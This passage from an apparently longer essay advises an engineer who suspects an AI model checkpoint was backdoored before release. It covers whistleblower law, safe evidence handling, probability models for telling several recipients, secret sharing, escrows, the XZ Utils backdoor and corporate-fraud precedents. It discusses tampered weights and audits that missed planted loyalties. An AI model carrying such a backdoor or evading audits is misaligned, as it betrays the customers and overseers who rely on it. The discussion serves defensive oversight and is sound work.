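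Winning a civil case doesn't rule out prosecution either. Gibbons Law Alert's *Employees Stealing Employer Confidential Information Not Immune From Criminal Charges* (2015) reports that the same court voted 6–1 in 2015 to let a criminal case proceed against Ivonne Saavedra, who had taken her employer's confidential documents to support a lawsuit. According to the law firm Littler, Saavedra argued that employers could now avoid the balancing test by reporting employees to a prosecutor. JD Supra quotes the judges' reply that *Quinlan* "did not endorse self-help as an alternative to the legal process".

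A court could apply these decisions to a sabotage report only by analogy. The engineer found the mismatch during assigned work, which resembles *Kempcke*. Searching the security team member's folders would look more like *O'Day*, even if the system allowed it.

Gathering evidence might also be a crime. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids exceeding authorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. Opening files that are off limits does violate it, but the court left undecided whether a written policy alone can put a file off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed. California's computer-crime law also covers people who use their access to copy data without permission. The engineer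 should therefore never borrow a password or get around an access restriction to obtain better evidence.

### The more generous European rule

Under Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, people who make a protected report are not liable for how they acquired the information unless acquiring it was itself a crime. The directive's preamble extends this protection to copying documents and removing them from the premises in breach of contract. It also covers reading a colleague's emails or opening files outside one's normal work. Hacking and physical trespass are still governed by national criminal law.

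An engineer in Paris who takes home a log extract may therefore have a defence that one in San Francisco lacks. But the directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, so the engineer must identify such a breach. The engineer must also reasonably believe that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal the breach. It would be hard to argue that disclosing an entire model was necessary when a hash and a log extract would be enough.

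OpenAI's policy has an EU appendix that lists the danger of evidence being destroyed as one ground for telling the public. It doesn't address taking documents.

| What the engineer does | What survives if the culprit deletes the originals | Main risk to the engineer in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps dated notes and hashes at work | A description, and a way to identify any remaining copy, if the culprit doesn't find the notes | Low |
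| Gives those notes to a personal lawyer | The same, with an independent date | A dispute over company policy |
| Gives the lawyer a log extract | The words of the log | Dismissal, and the question of why notes were not enough |
| Copies the checkpoint to a personal drive | The whole file | Dismissal, a lawsuit and possibly prosecution |
| Searches a colleague's private files | Possibly evidence of who did it | The same, plus a possible computer-crime charge |

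### Talking outside the suspect system

Careful evidence handling won't help an engineer who discusses the evidence over company email that the culprit can read. Incident responders solve this with out-of-band communication, a channel that doesn't depend on the system under suspicion. A 2012 guide from NIST, the US standards institute, advised response teams to prepare several such methods, including paper and meeting in person. NIST replaced the guide in 2025. A 2020 advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in four other countries lists discussing an incident over the affected network as a common mistake. It also warns against fixing affected machines before responders have secured the data, because doing so can destroy evidence and alert the intruder.

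This guidance assumes that the organisation has authorised a team and chosen its backup channel. A lone engineer who moves colleagues to a private messaging app may be breaking a rule like the one in OpenAI's policy. Talking in person avoids this problem, as does using a channel that the company has already approved for security emergencies and that the suspects can't read.

The engineer should use a personal phone and account to contact a lawyer, and avoid opening that account on a work laptop. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to a lawyer from a work computer were not confidential, because the employer had warned staff that it might monitor them.

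### Why weights need more care than documents

Leaked weights can do more harm than an embarrassing memo, because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Foreign intelligence services would like to steal weights, so a lawyer's office or a personal drive is a poor place to keep them. In the invented case, the copy might also carry a backdoor.

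Security details create a similar danger. If the report explains how someone got past the signing system and the company hasn't fixed the weakness, anyone who intercepts the report can exploit the weakness. The engineer can tell the lawyer that a bypass exists and where the company keeps the technical record, without describing the steps. If outside investigators later need the weights, they can examine them on a secure machine that the company or a court controls.

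### Legal advice before the release date

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It warns that company promises may be legally unenforceable because most US technology firms can dismiss staff at will. A lawyer can work out which protections apply and help the engineer document the problem in ways the law protects. AIWI refers people to lawyers who work for free and runs a service that lets them question technical experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

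One objection to consulting a lawyer first is that the model ships in two weeks, and finding a lawyer who understands both employment law and trade secrets could take several days. The lawyer's duty is also to the engineer, not to the customers a backdoor would harm. A cautious lawyer might advise the engineer to say nothing because that may be safest for the engineer, even if a harmful model is then released.

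But the engineer doesn't need a lawyer to check the hash or report that it doesn't match, since both are part of the release job. Legal advice matters most before the engineer takes documents out of the company or hands over confidential material. The reason to wait, even briefly, before raising the mismatch is that raising it could tip off the culprit.

In the invented case, the engineer could write the record, compute the hashes and ask the storage team to keep the files on the first day, then call a lawyer that evening without sending any documents. The engineer could sensibly set a limit of perhaps three working days to get advice and confirm that the team has kept the files. After that, the engineer should ask the company to delay the release, even if the lawyer has not finished. If the company brings the launch forward to the next morning, the engineer should report the mismatch immediately,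 in neutral words. The culprit might then destroy some evidence, but customers would not be building on an unchecked model.

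## Telling several parties at once

Three working days into the invented case, the engineer has a dated record, a hash in a lawyer's file and confirmation that the storage team has kept the files. The engineer now has to ask for a delay, and whoever receives that request could suppress it. Multi-party disclosure means giving the same report to several recipients at once so that no one recipient can suppress it. However, each extra recipient might alert the culprit.

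### A simple model of the choice

Suppose each recipient has a 10% chance of being compromised, and an honest one has a 60% chance of acting on the report, for example by holding the release until someone has compared the checkpoints. An honest recipient might not act because they are busy, unconvinced or afraid. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

A single recipient then acts with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and tips off the culprit with a probability of 10%. If the engineer tells three recipients whose loyalties are unrelated, the report fails only when all three do nothing:

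Chance that somebody acts = 1 − (1 − 0.54)³ ≈ 90%

Chance of a tip-off = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Loyalties inside a company are usually related. The heads of security, legal and research may all answer to the same executive. If there is a 20% chance that all internal recipients are compromised together, and the separate 10% risks apply the rest of the time, three internal recipients produce action only 0.8 × 90% ≈ 72% of the time. If the engineer replaces one of them with an equally reliable outsider, the figure rises to about 83%, because the outsider can still act when everyone inside is compromised. The risk of a tip-off is 0.2 + 0.8 × 27% ≈ 42% in both cases.

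| Who receives the report | Somebody acts | Culprit is tipped off | Somebody acts and there is no tip-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One recipient, no shared risk | 54% | 10% | 54% |
| Three recipients, no shared risk | 90% | 27% | 68% |
| One internal, with the shared risk | 43% | 28% | 43% |
| Three internal, with the shared risk | 72% | 42% | 55% |
| Two internal and one external | 83% | 42% | 55% |
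| Two external | 79% | 19% | 68% |

Replacing an insider with an outsider raises the chance of action by 11 percentage points but doesn't raise the figure in the last column. The whole increase comes from cases where everyone inside is compromised and the culprit already knows. To act in those cases, the outsider needs evidence that the culprit can no longer destroy, so the engineer should secure it before telling anyone.

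Once the evidence is safe, tipping off the culprit does much less damage, and each additional recipient improves the odds that someone acts. If the evidence is not yet safe, extra recipients soon stop helping. With no shared risk among the recipients, the chance that someone acts and nobody tips off the culprit is 68% with two or three recipients and 64% with four.

An outsider is probably less likely to act than an insider, because an outsider usually can't stop a release and may not understand the evidence. If an honest outsider acts only 30% of the time, the chance that someone in the mixed group acts is 73%, still slightly higher than for three insiders. The chance for two outsiders alone falls from 79% to 47%. The engineer therefore needs both insiders who can stop the launch and an outsider who doesn't depend on them.

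The model omits two other problems. First, honest recipients may carelessly let the news slip. If each does so 5% of the time, the tip-off risk with three unrelated recipients rises from 27% to 37%. Second, honest recipients may do nothing because each assumes that another is dealing with it. Even so, telling three people works better than telling one unless each honest recipient acts less than about a quarter of the time. The engineer can make inaction less likely by making a specific request of each person, such as asking the release manager to hold the launch and the training lead to confirm the recorded hash.

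### One at a time or all together

The engineer could instead tell one person, wait, and tell the next only if nothing happens. With three unrelated recipients, the chance that somebody eventually acts is still 90% in the model, but the tip-off risk falls from 27% to 15%, because one of them often acts before the engineer has told all three.

Telling people in sequence takes time, and the delay is most harmful when the first recipient is compromised. The culprit has the whole waiting period to destroy evidence or have the engineer suspended, while no honest recipient knows about the problem. If the engineer waits three days between reports, the last recipient hears about it on day nine of the fourteen before release. Telling people in sequence makes most sense when there is no deadline and the evidence is still exposed. In the invented case, the engineer has a deadline and has already secured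 what evidence they can, so sending all the reports within a few minutes is better.

Each copy should mention that other people have it too, so that a compromised recipient sees little point in suppressing it. Whether to name them is harder to decide, because names let honest recipients coordinate but also give the culprit a list of people to pressure. In the model, an internal recipient is about as likely to be compromised (28%) as to be honest and do nothing (29%), so neither danger clearly outweighs the other. One compromise is to name the insiders to each other but withhold the outsider's name.

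### Sealed evidence held by several trustees

The engineer may want outsiders to hold evidence that they cannot read yet. If so, the engineer can encrypt the evidence and split the key among several trustees, so that a set number of them must cooperate to open it.

Suppose up to *f* of the *n* trustees may be dishonest. Opening must take more than *f* of them, or the dishonest ones could open the package by themselves and show it to the culprit. The honest trustees must also be able to open it when all *f* dishonest ones refuse. At least *f* + 1 honest trustees are therefore necessary in addition to the *f* dishonest ones, which gives:

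n ≥ 2f + 1

Protecting against one possible traitor takes at least three trustees and a rule that any two can open the package. With only two trustees, a traitor could block the opening if both must agree, or leak the contents if one is enough.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979) worked out how to divide a key this way, so that any *k* shares reveal the secret but *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. When two of three trustees are needed, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, the trustees receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, so that someone with one share has no reason to favour any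 value over another. A rule requiring three trustees uses a parabola instead of a line.

If each trustee independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that dishonest trustees can open the package early or block its opening is 10% with a single trustee, 2.8% when opening it takes two of three trustees, and about 0.9% when it takes three of five. Like the earlier figures, these assume independence. Three trustees whom the same chief executive can dismiss offer little more protection than one.

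Secret sharing protects a master key for the internet's domain-name system. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter on cryptography, explains that any five of seven key-holders can rebuild that key. Four thieves could not rebuild it, but three key-holders could block a recovery by refusing to take part. Requiring four of seven would balance the two risks, since theft and obstruction would each take four people. That balance matters for evidence of sabotage because a culprit gains as much if nobody can open the evidence as if it leaks.

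Instead of refusing to hand over a share, a dishonest trustee could hand over a false one, which would yield a useless key when combined with a genuine share. The engineer can guard against this by giving every trustee a hash of the evidence, so they can check the result and try another pair of shares if it's wrong. Encryption can't stop a trustee from telling the culprit that a sealed package exists, so the engineer should describe the package as vaguely as the trustees will accept.

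Trustees also need a written rule for when to open the sealed package, for example if the company releases the model without comparing the checkpoints. Until they open it, they can't read the evidence or act on it, so the package can supplement a report but not replace one. Taking the material out of the company may still be unlawful for the engineer, even if it is encrypted.

### Escrows that wait for a second report

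Some employees stay silent because they don't want to be the only accuser. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) analyses a remedy called an allegation escrow. A person deposits an allegation with an intermediary, who forwards it only after receiving a set number of allegations against the same individual. The paper discusses using it for corporate and public whistleblowing as well as sexual harassment.

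Callisto, a US non-profit, runs such a system for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor enters the state where the assault happened, their own contact details, and something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social-media account. The entries stay encrypted until two of them match. Callisto's chief executive said in Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence* that the organisation learns of a match before the survivors do. A legal counsellor can then see the entries and advise the survivors.

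Over half a million students on 38 campuses had access to Callisto's escrow by the end of the 2021–22 academic year, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. Callisto opened the service to every US college in autumn 2023 and has since had users in 49 states and some matches involving three or more survivors. This shows that people will use an escrow for very sensitive allegations, but access and sign-ups don't measure how often a deposit is matched with another.

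The US military has a similar programme called CATCH. According to the *CATCH Fact Sheet SVC VLC* from SAPRO, the Pentagon's sexual-assault prevention office, specially assigned investigators at the programme's headquarters compare the entries, rather than anyone at the victim's base. An escrow for AI companies would also need the matching to be done where no suspect has influence.

The closest existing service is the digital safe run by Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in technology companies and government. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab helped build the safe. According to the lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows*, it is meant to check that the depositor works at the company, store the report encrypted, and unlock it only when enough other reports arrive about the same company and subject. Matching by company and subject suits the engineer better than Callisto's method of matching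 by perpetrator, because the engineer doesn't know who the culprit is.

Psst's co-founder, Jennifer Gibson, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the organisation received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year. These included submissions by 55 employees to a test version of the safe. One disclosure came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who later sued its owner, Meta, for allegedly ignoring serious security flaws. Baig's case shows that a senior security insider was willing to use the service, but it doesn't show that matching played any part in his lawsuit.

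*Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that Psst's staff were still reading and matching deposits themselves while the organisation developed an algorithm to do the matching. Gibson told TIME that the aim was "to remove me from the process", so that a human lawyer would see a report only after a match. Until the algorithm works, a depositor has to trust Psst's staff as well as its encryption.

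Checking that depositors are real employees keeps out pranksters, but a saboteur inside the company would pass the check. The saboteur could deposit a false report about the same model and wait to see who else had reported it. Callisto alerts the intermediary first, which would help if the lawyers question each depositor before introducing anyone.

Time is a bigger problem for the engineer. If four colleagues have each noticed something odd, and each has a 5% chance of depositing a report before the release, the chance that at least one does is about 19%. The engineer can't rely on that with two weeks left. An escrow is more useful for scattered signs that nobody would report alone, such as an unexplained training run that one person noticed in March and an unapproved dataset that another found in June.

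### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented case of someone reporting sabotage while avoiding the saboteur comes from open-source software. XZ Utils is a free compression package that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin harmless improvements.

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). During 2022, accounts under other names, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin, who had written about long-term mental health problems, gave Tan a growing role. In November 2022 Collin replaced the personal address for bug reports with one that reached them both. By March 2023, nearly a year before inserting the backdoor, Tan was publishing releases. Tan had also redirected the reports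 from Google's automated bug-finding service, which were the most likely to expose the backdoor, to Tan's own address.

Tan added the backdoor in February 2024. Most of it was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, where people reading the public source code wouldn't see it. On some Linux systems, the compression library loads alongside the program that handles remote logins, so the backdoor's owner could run commands on them without logging in.

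Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (*Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln*, 2024) that an automated test had produced a warning about the library in late February, but he had no time to investigate and suppressed it. Weeks later, while measuring small differences in database speed, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. In his published test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it (Freund, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024).

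At first Freund thought the problem was in Debian, the Linux distribution he was using, and sent its security team a preliminary report. If somebody at Debian had planted the backdoor, the report might have tipped them off. Freund then traced the code to XZ Utils. He considered whether someone had broken into the maintainer's system, but thought it less likely because Tan had been discussing supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks.

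He therefore told a private mailing list for the security teams of many Linux distributions, rather than the XZ project. One of the distributions informed CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In *xz backdoor*, Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) later confirmed that the project's contact address had forwarded mail to Tan until 30 March, the day after Freund went public. Until then, anyone who followed the project's instructions for reporting a bug would have alerted the saboteur.

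Members of the private list kept the finding secret for one day. The list's moderator, Solar Designer (2024), explained afterwards that some distributions wanted time to restore the older version before anyone published the reason. Nobody knew how the culprit would react, so it seemed safer to have fewer vulnerable machines before the finding became public. Other groups, including CISA, were also making plans that the members didn't want to disrupt.

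The security researcher Tavis Ormandy (2024) disagreed. He said he would have argued for immediate public discussion, because an attacker might respond aggressively to any published fix and defenders don't normally withhold fixes for that reason. Anderson (2024) thought the group had handled this case acceptably but pointed out that other organisations also needed warnings. Freund replied to Ormandy that he would have hesitated to use the list at all if its members didn't get a short time to prepare. The delay let users of several distributions install an update as soon as they heard the news, but it also left people outside the list exposed for another day without knowing it.

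Freund's warning came weeks before the backdoor would have reached the main versions of Debian and Red Hat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library*. The distributions could remove the backdoor without knowing who was responsible. In *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024), Reuters could not establish who Tan was or whom Tan worked for, though many people who examined the work suspected an intelligence service.

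### What disclosure guidance adds

Freund departed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual procedure for security flaws. In that procedure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes the software, and the vendor gets time to prepare a fix before the flaw is made public. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, starts with the finder contacting the vendor through its standard reporting channel. It also advises everyone involved to avoid depending on a single point of contact. The XZ project had two people behind its contact address, but one of them was the saboteur and could read everything sent there.

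CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, says in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that it knows of no requirement for a finder to tell the vendor at all. If the vendor has a history of mistreating people who report flaws, the finder can publish, report anonymously, or ask a coordinator to pass on the information without revealing who supplied it.

CERT/CC's list of common problems does not include a vendor that planted the flaw. Anonymity would protect the engineer from retaliation, but an anonymous message would still warn a compromised recipient. The engineer would have to ask the coordinator to keep the report from the company, or at least from particular people there.

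The timing also fits badly. If the parties haven't agreed a publication date, CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive only after at least six weeks without a reply. By then the model in the invented case would have been on the market for a month. But CERT/CC advises ending the secrecy immediately when there is evidence that attackers are using a flaw. Someone who planted a backdoor presumably intends to use it, which is a reason to prefer days of secrecy to weeks. The guide also warns that the chance of a leak "grows dramatically" as more parties join, which supports keeping the group small.

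FIRST's guidance treats a product still under development as having no affected users, so the vendor can fix a flaw without coordinating with anyone. One exception is when the vendor and the person who found the flaw disagree. Under this guidance, the engineer would normally have no reason to involve outsiders before launch. That makes sense for an accidental bug, which the vendor wants to fix, but a saboteur inside the company wants the flaw to ship.

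### Why XZ was easier to report

Freund could prove his claim to strangers. He published the hidden script and the malicious code, along with a program, written by someone else, that checked whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. Readers could also inspect the same release files. But if the engineer gives an outsider a hash and a log extract, the outsider has to take the engineer's word for where they came from, because only the company has the checkpoint. Even with the weights, an outsider might find nothing, since Lamerton and Roger's audits mostly missed loyalties that the researchers had planted themselves.

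The security teams Freund told could also act without Tan's consent, because each distribution controlled what it shipped and could return to an older version. But nobody outside the AI company can restore the original checkpoint. An outside recipient can question executives, warn a customer or use any legal powers it has, all of which are slower. This is the main reason to doubt the model's 60% figure for outsiders.

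Publicity is also less useful before a model's release. Freund announced what users should remove from their machines. An announcement about the unreleased checkpoint would protect no current users, and it could harm an innocent member of the security team. After release, customers could act on a public warning, but attackers would also learn from it that there might be a trigger worth looking for.

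A model with downloadable weights is closer to XZ, because outsiders can compare files and developers who use the model can go back to an earlier version, though some may not. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) found the XZ backdoor still present in public Docker images, which are ready-made software packages, more than a year after it was discovered. A corrupted model could persist in the same way, so it is much better to stop one before release.

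Like Freund, the engineer can still leave out the suspect and go to people with the power to act. This is harder inside a company, because Freund knew whom to avoid once he had traced the code, while the engineer has only an account name. A reasonable first group would be the release manager, who can hold the launch; the training lead, who recorded the original hash; and one outsider whom no executive at the company can dismiss. The security team would normally be included, but the deleted log entry points to an account there. The engineer can leave the team out of the first message without accusing anyone.

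## Going past management: procedures from corporate fraud

The engineer's first group of recipients includes one person whom no executive can dismiss. US corporate law has tried for decades to ensure that companies have such people, because accounting frauds often involve the executives who would normally receive reports of them. Congress strengthened the law in July 2002, after frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. An employee had raised the alarm at each company, with very different results.

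### WorldCom: from the auditors to the board

Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department. She reported day to day to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, but she could also go to the audit committee, the directors who oversaw the accounts.

In May 2002 her team began examining odd transfers in the ledgers. WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its calls, and somebody had moved part of these payments, called "line costs", from expenses to investments. A company that pays $100 in line costs should deduct all of it from that year's profit. If it books the payment as an investment lasting ten years, it deducts only $10 that year, and its profit looks $90 higher.

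The team worked partly at night, and one auditor, Gene Morse, copied the suspicious entries to a disc in case somebody destroyed them. But the suspects soon knew about the inquiry. According to WorldCom's first statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, Cooper discussed the entries with Sullivan and with the controller, David Myers. In a later sworn account to the SEC, WorldCom added that on 11 June Sullivan asked Cooper to put off the review until the third quarter. She carried on, and about a day later she and a colleague, Glyn Smith, contacted Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the audit committee.

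The committee brought in the outside auditor, KPMG. A charging document from the Department of Justice shows that KPMG had replaced Arthur Andersen only in mid-May, so it had no earlier work on these accounts to defend. Accounting Today's *WorldCom Fraud may be Largest in History* reports that KPMG notified the SEC. On 24 June Andersen told WorldCom that nobody could rely on its audit of the 2001 accounts. The next day the company announced about $3.8 billion in improper transfers, dismissed Sullivan and accepted Myers's resignation. It had reported a profit of $1.4 billion for 2001 when it should have reported a loss.

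Sullivan knew about the inquiry for at least two weeks before he lost his job. His knowing did little damage because the auditors already had copies and the false entries were spread through a ledger that many people used. The engineer in the invented case has a hash and a promise from the storage team, which is weaker protection.

WorldCom made its public announcement thirteen days after the matter reached Bobbitt. The engineer has eleven days left before the release. Getting a release put on hold should take less time than establishing that a company's accounts are false, but WorldCom was a fast case with a willing committee chairman, so the engineer has little time to spare.

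### Enron: a review by the firms that approved the deals

Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned abruptly in August 2001, and chairman Kenneth Lay took over. Sherron Watkins, a vice president under finance chief Andrew Fastow, sent Lay an anonymous memo warning about partnerships Fastow had used to hide losses. She soon identified herself and met Lay. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported her testimony that Lay was "a bit skeptical" because Enron's lawyers and accountants had already vetted the deals, as had Arthur Andersen and the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

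Lay had Vinson & Elkins investigate, although Watkins had warned that the firm had a conflict of interest. In its report, the firm described its task as deciding whether the facts she had raised justified further independent investigation. According to Fox News, two congressmen said that senior Enron officials had also told the lawyers not to second-guess the accounting advice or analyse the transactions in detail. The lawyers concluded that no wider inquiry was necessary. Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints* reports that one of them, Max Hendrick, later testified that office gossip and footnotes in financial reports had fuelled many of her concerns.

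The main suspect, Fastow, also found out. Fox News' *Enron Whistleblower Testifies Before House Panel* reports Watkins's testimony that he wanted her fired and her computer seized. Enron moved her to another department, which she had requested according to PBS (2002), and Hendrick testified that the review found no sign of attempted retaliation. Meanwhile, staff at Andersen, which was assisting the review, destroyed many Enron documents.

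At the end of October, Lay promised Watkins that he would replace both firms. The next day, Fox News reports, he told her that a special committee would be set up instead. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. The committee's report later confirmed her analysis of one group of deals, according to the opening of a U.S. House hearing.

The hearing record also lists at least five other people whom Watkins told, including Enron's head of human resources, an Andersen partner and the managing partner of Vinson & Elkins. This was a form of multi-party disclosure, but the people she told either worked for Enron or belonged to firms that had advised it. None was an independent director, so they had much the same reason to ignore her concerns.

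Watkins also thought that Skilling and Fastow had duped Lay. In 2006 a jury found Lay guilty of taking part in the fraud, though a judge vacated the conviction because Lay died before appealing. An engineer who reports suspected sabotage to a trusted senior executive could likewise be reporting it to someone involved.

Besides choosing a better recipient, Cooper had a job that entitled her to examine the ledgers and gave her a direct route to the directors. Like her, the engineer found the anomaly during assigned work, but the engineer probably has no more access to the board than Watkins did. Cooper's report exposed the fraud but did not save WorldCom, which also went bankrupt, in July 2002.

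### Routes that the law provides

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301, now part of *§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code, keeps companies off US stock exchanges unless they have an audit committee of independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The committee must set up a way for employees to report "questionable accounting or auditing matters" confidentially and anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. An Enron committee with those powers could have chosen a law firm that had never worked on the partnerships.

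Section 301 does not require the committee to act on a complaint. Anonymity may make action less likely. Research by James Hunton and Jacob Rose found that audit committee members appeared less willing to pursue anonymous allegations, according to strategy+business.

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, works differently because it binds the outside auditor. The sequence is as follows:

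1. The auditor comes across signs of an illegal act during an audit. It must work out whether the act probably happened, inform the appropriate level of management, and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
2. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not dealt with it, and the failure would justify a qualified audit report or resignation.
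3. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign, but it must still send the report.

The last step stops an auditor from resigning without reporting the problem. Once the board has the auditor's report, the SEC should learn of it within two business days, even if every director wants to conceal it. But the earlier steps need only happen "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline, and management learns of the problem at the start, so a guilty finance chief could have weeks to prepare.

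Auditors rarely reach the end of this sequence. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 29 reports from 1996 to May 2003. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies, was investigating ten and had closed the other eleven cases without formal action. The SEC had also brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years.

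The accountants' professional body told GAO that the number of reports is low because companies usually fix the problem once the auditor raises it. The SEC also thinks the threat of a report gives auditors leverage over management. Both may be right, but the number would also be low if auditors preferred not to notice problems.

An SEC rule called Part 205, in force since August 2003, requires lawyers who represent a public company before the SEC to report evidence of a material violation to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If that officer does not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors or the whole board. In serious cases the lawyer may also go to the SEC, but does not have to.

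Part 205 also covers cases where the usual recipient of a report may be compromised. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the legal chief and the chief executive would be futile can go straight to the directors. Companies may instead set up a special legal compliance committee to receive reports. This committee normally has to tell both executives about each report, according to the rule's text on LegalFix. The futility exception also covers that notice, so a lawyer who suspects either executive should invoke it explicitly.

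| Route | Who has the duty | Who hears first | If nobody deals with the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 301 | The audit committee of a listed company | Whoever runs the complaint channel for the committee | Nothing happens automatically |
| Section 10A | The outside auditor | Management and the audit committee | The full board, then the SEC |
| Part 205 | Lawyers representing the company before the SEC | The legal chief or chief executive, unless that would be futile | Independent directors or the full board |

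An AI engineer could not rely on any of these routes. Section 301 covers only listed companies, and its complaint channel is for accounting. Section 10A counts a breach of any law as an illegal act, which could include computer crime. But the duty to go to the board and the SEC applies only if the act materially affects the accounts. The section also covers private companies only once they have filed to sell shares to the public.

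Part 205 may apply to more than the corporate fraud that prompted it, because it also covers breaches of fiduciary duty, the obligation of executives to act for the company and not for themselves. A chief executive who secretly trained the company's model to serve the chief executive would plausibly breach that duty. An engineer at a public company might therefore start the process by telling one of its securities lawyers, though the lawyer would first have to recognise that a mismatched hash can be evidence of wrongdoing.

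### How frauds come to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) draws on 2,402 cases of workplace fraud from 143 countries and territories. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected them by asking its members to describe the largest workplace fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. External audits exposed at most 5%.

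Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds, but theirs were the largest and took longest to find.

| Position of the culprit | Median loss | Median time before discovery | Dismissed afterwards | Not punished by the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

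Most of these victims were not large listed companies with independent boards. Even so, reports went to management strikingly often. When employees did not use a formal channel, they most often went to their direct supervisor (32%). After a fraud was discovered, management heard about it in 64% of cases and an independent audit committee in 13%.

ACFE included only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. Frauds that executives successfully hid are missing, so 16% is probably too low for all frauds. The figure is in the same range as the 20% chance, assumed earlier, that everyone inside the company is compromised together. The comparison is only a rough check, because people steal money far more often than they tamper with models, and for different reasons.

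Large US companies show a similar pattern. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported frauds in these companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that investors, auditors and the SEC were not the main detectors. An earlier version (2007) credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16%, the media and auditors with 14% each, and the SEC with 6%. People whose job was to look for fraud found only 35% before Sarbanes-Oxley and slightly more than half afterwards.

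The law may have caused the rise, but the scandals of 2001 and 2002 would have made auditors more careful anyway. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the economists' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing", except when they can sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered.

### Whether hotlines work

In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested complaint channels by sending four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. A fifth of the companies had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a bouncing email address or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond in time.

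An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes the design. Soltes drew the companies at random from large and mid-sized listed US firms, which are more likely than small ones to have compliance staff. In each inquiry, he asked the company what to do about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment or discrimination, and he allowed two weeks for an answer. One company took three weeks to reply to the bribery question, which it blamed on a problem with its mailbox, and after a delay that long the model in the invented case would be on sale.

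About 13% of the companies discouraged anonymous reports, and those with recent regulatory violations or signs of weak financial controls were more likely to do so. But more than 90% responded in time, which is evidence that hotlines are not mostly for show.

However, a company can reply to a report without investigating it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who found that callers had reported one theft scheme more than seven times over two years before anybody looked into it properly. Hotline staff also forward each report to whichever department seems most suitable. For suspected tampering, that could easily be the security team, where the engineer least wants the report to go.

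In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 US public companies, using records from the hotline provider NAVEX Global. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress had required internal reporting channels. A report of a tampered checkpoint would be even rarer, and the person who received it might not understand it.

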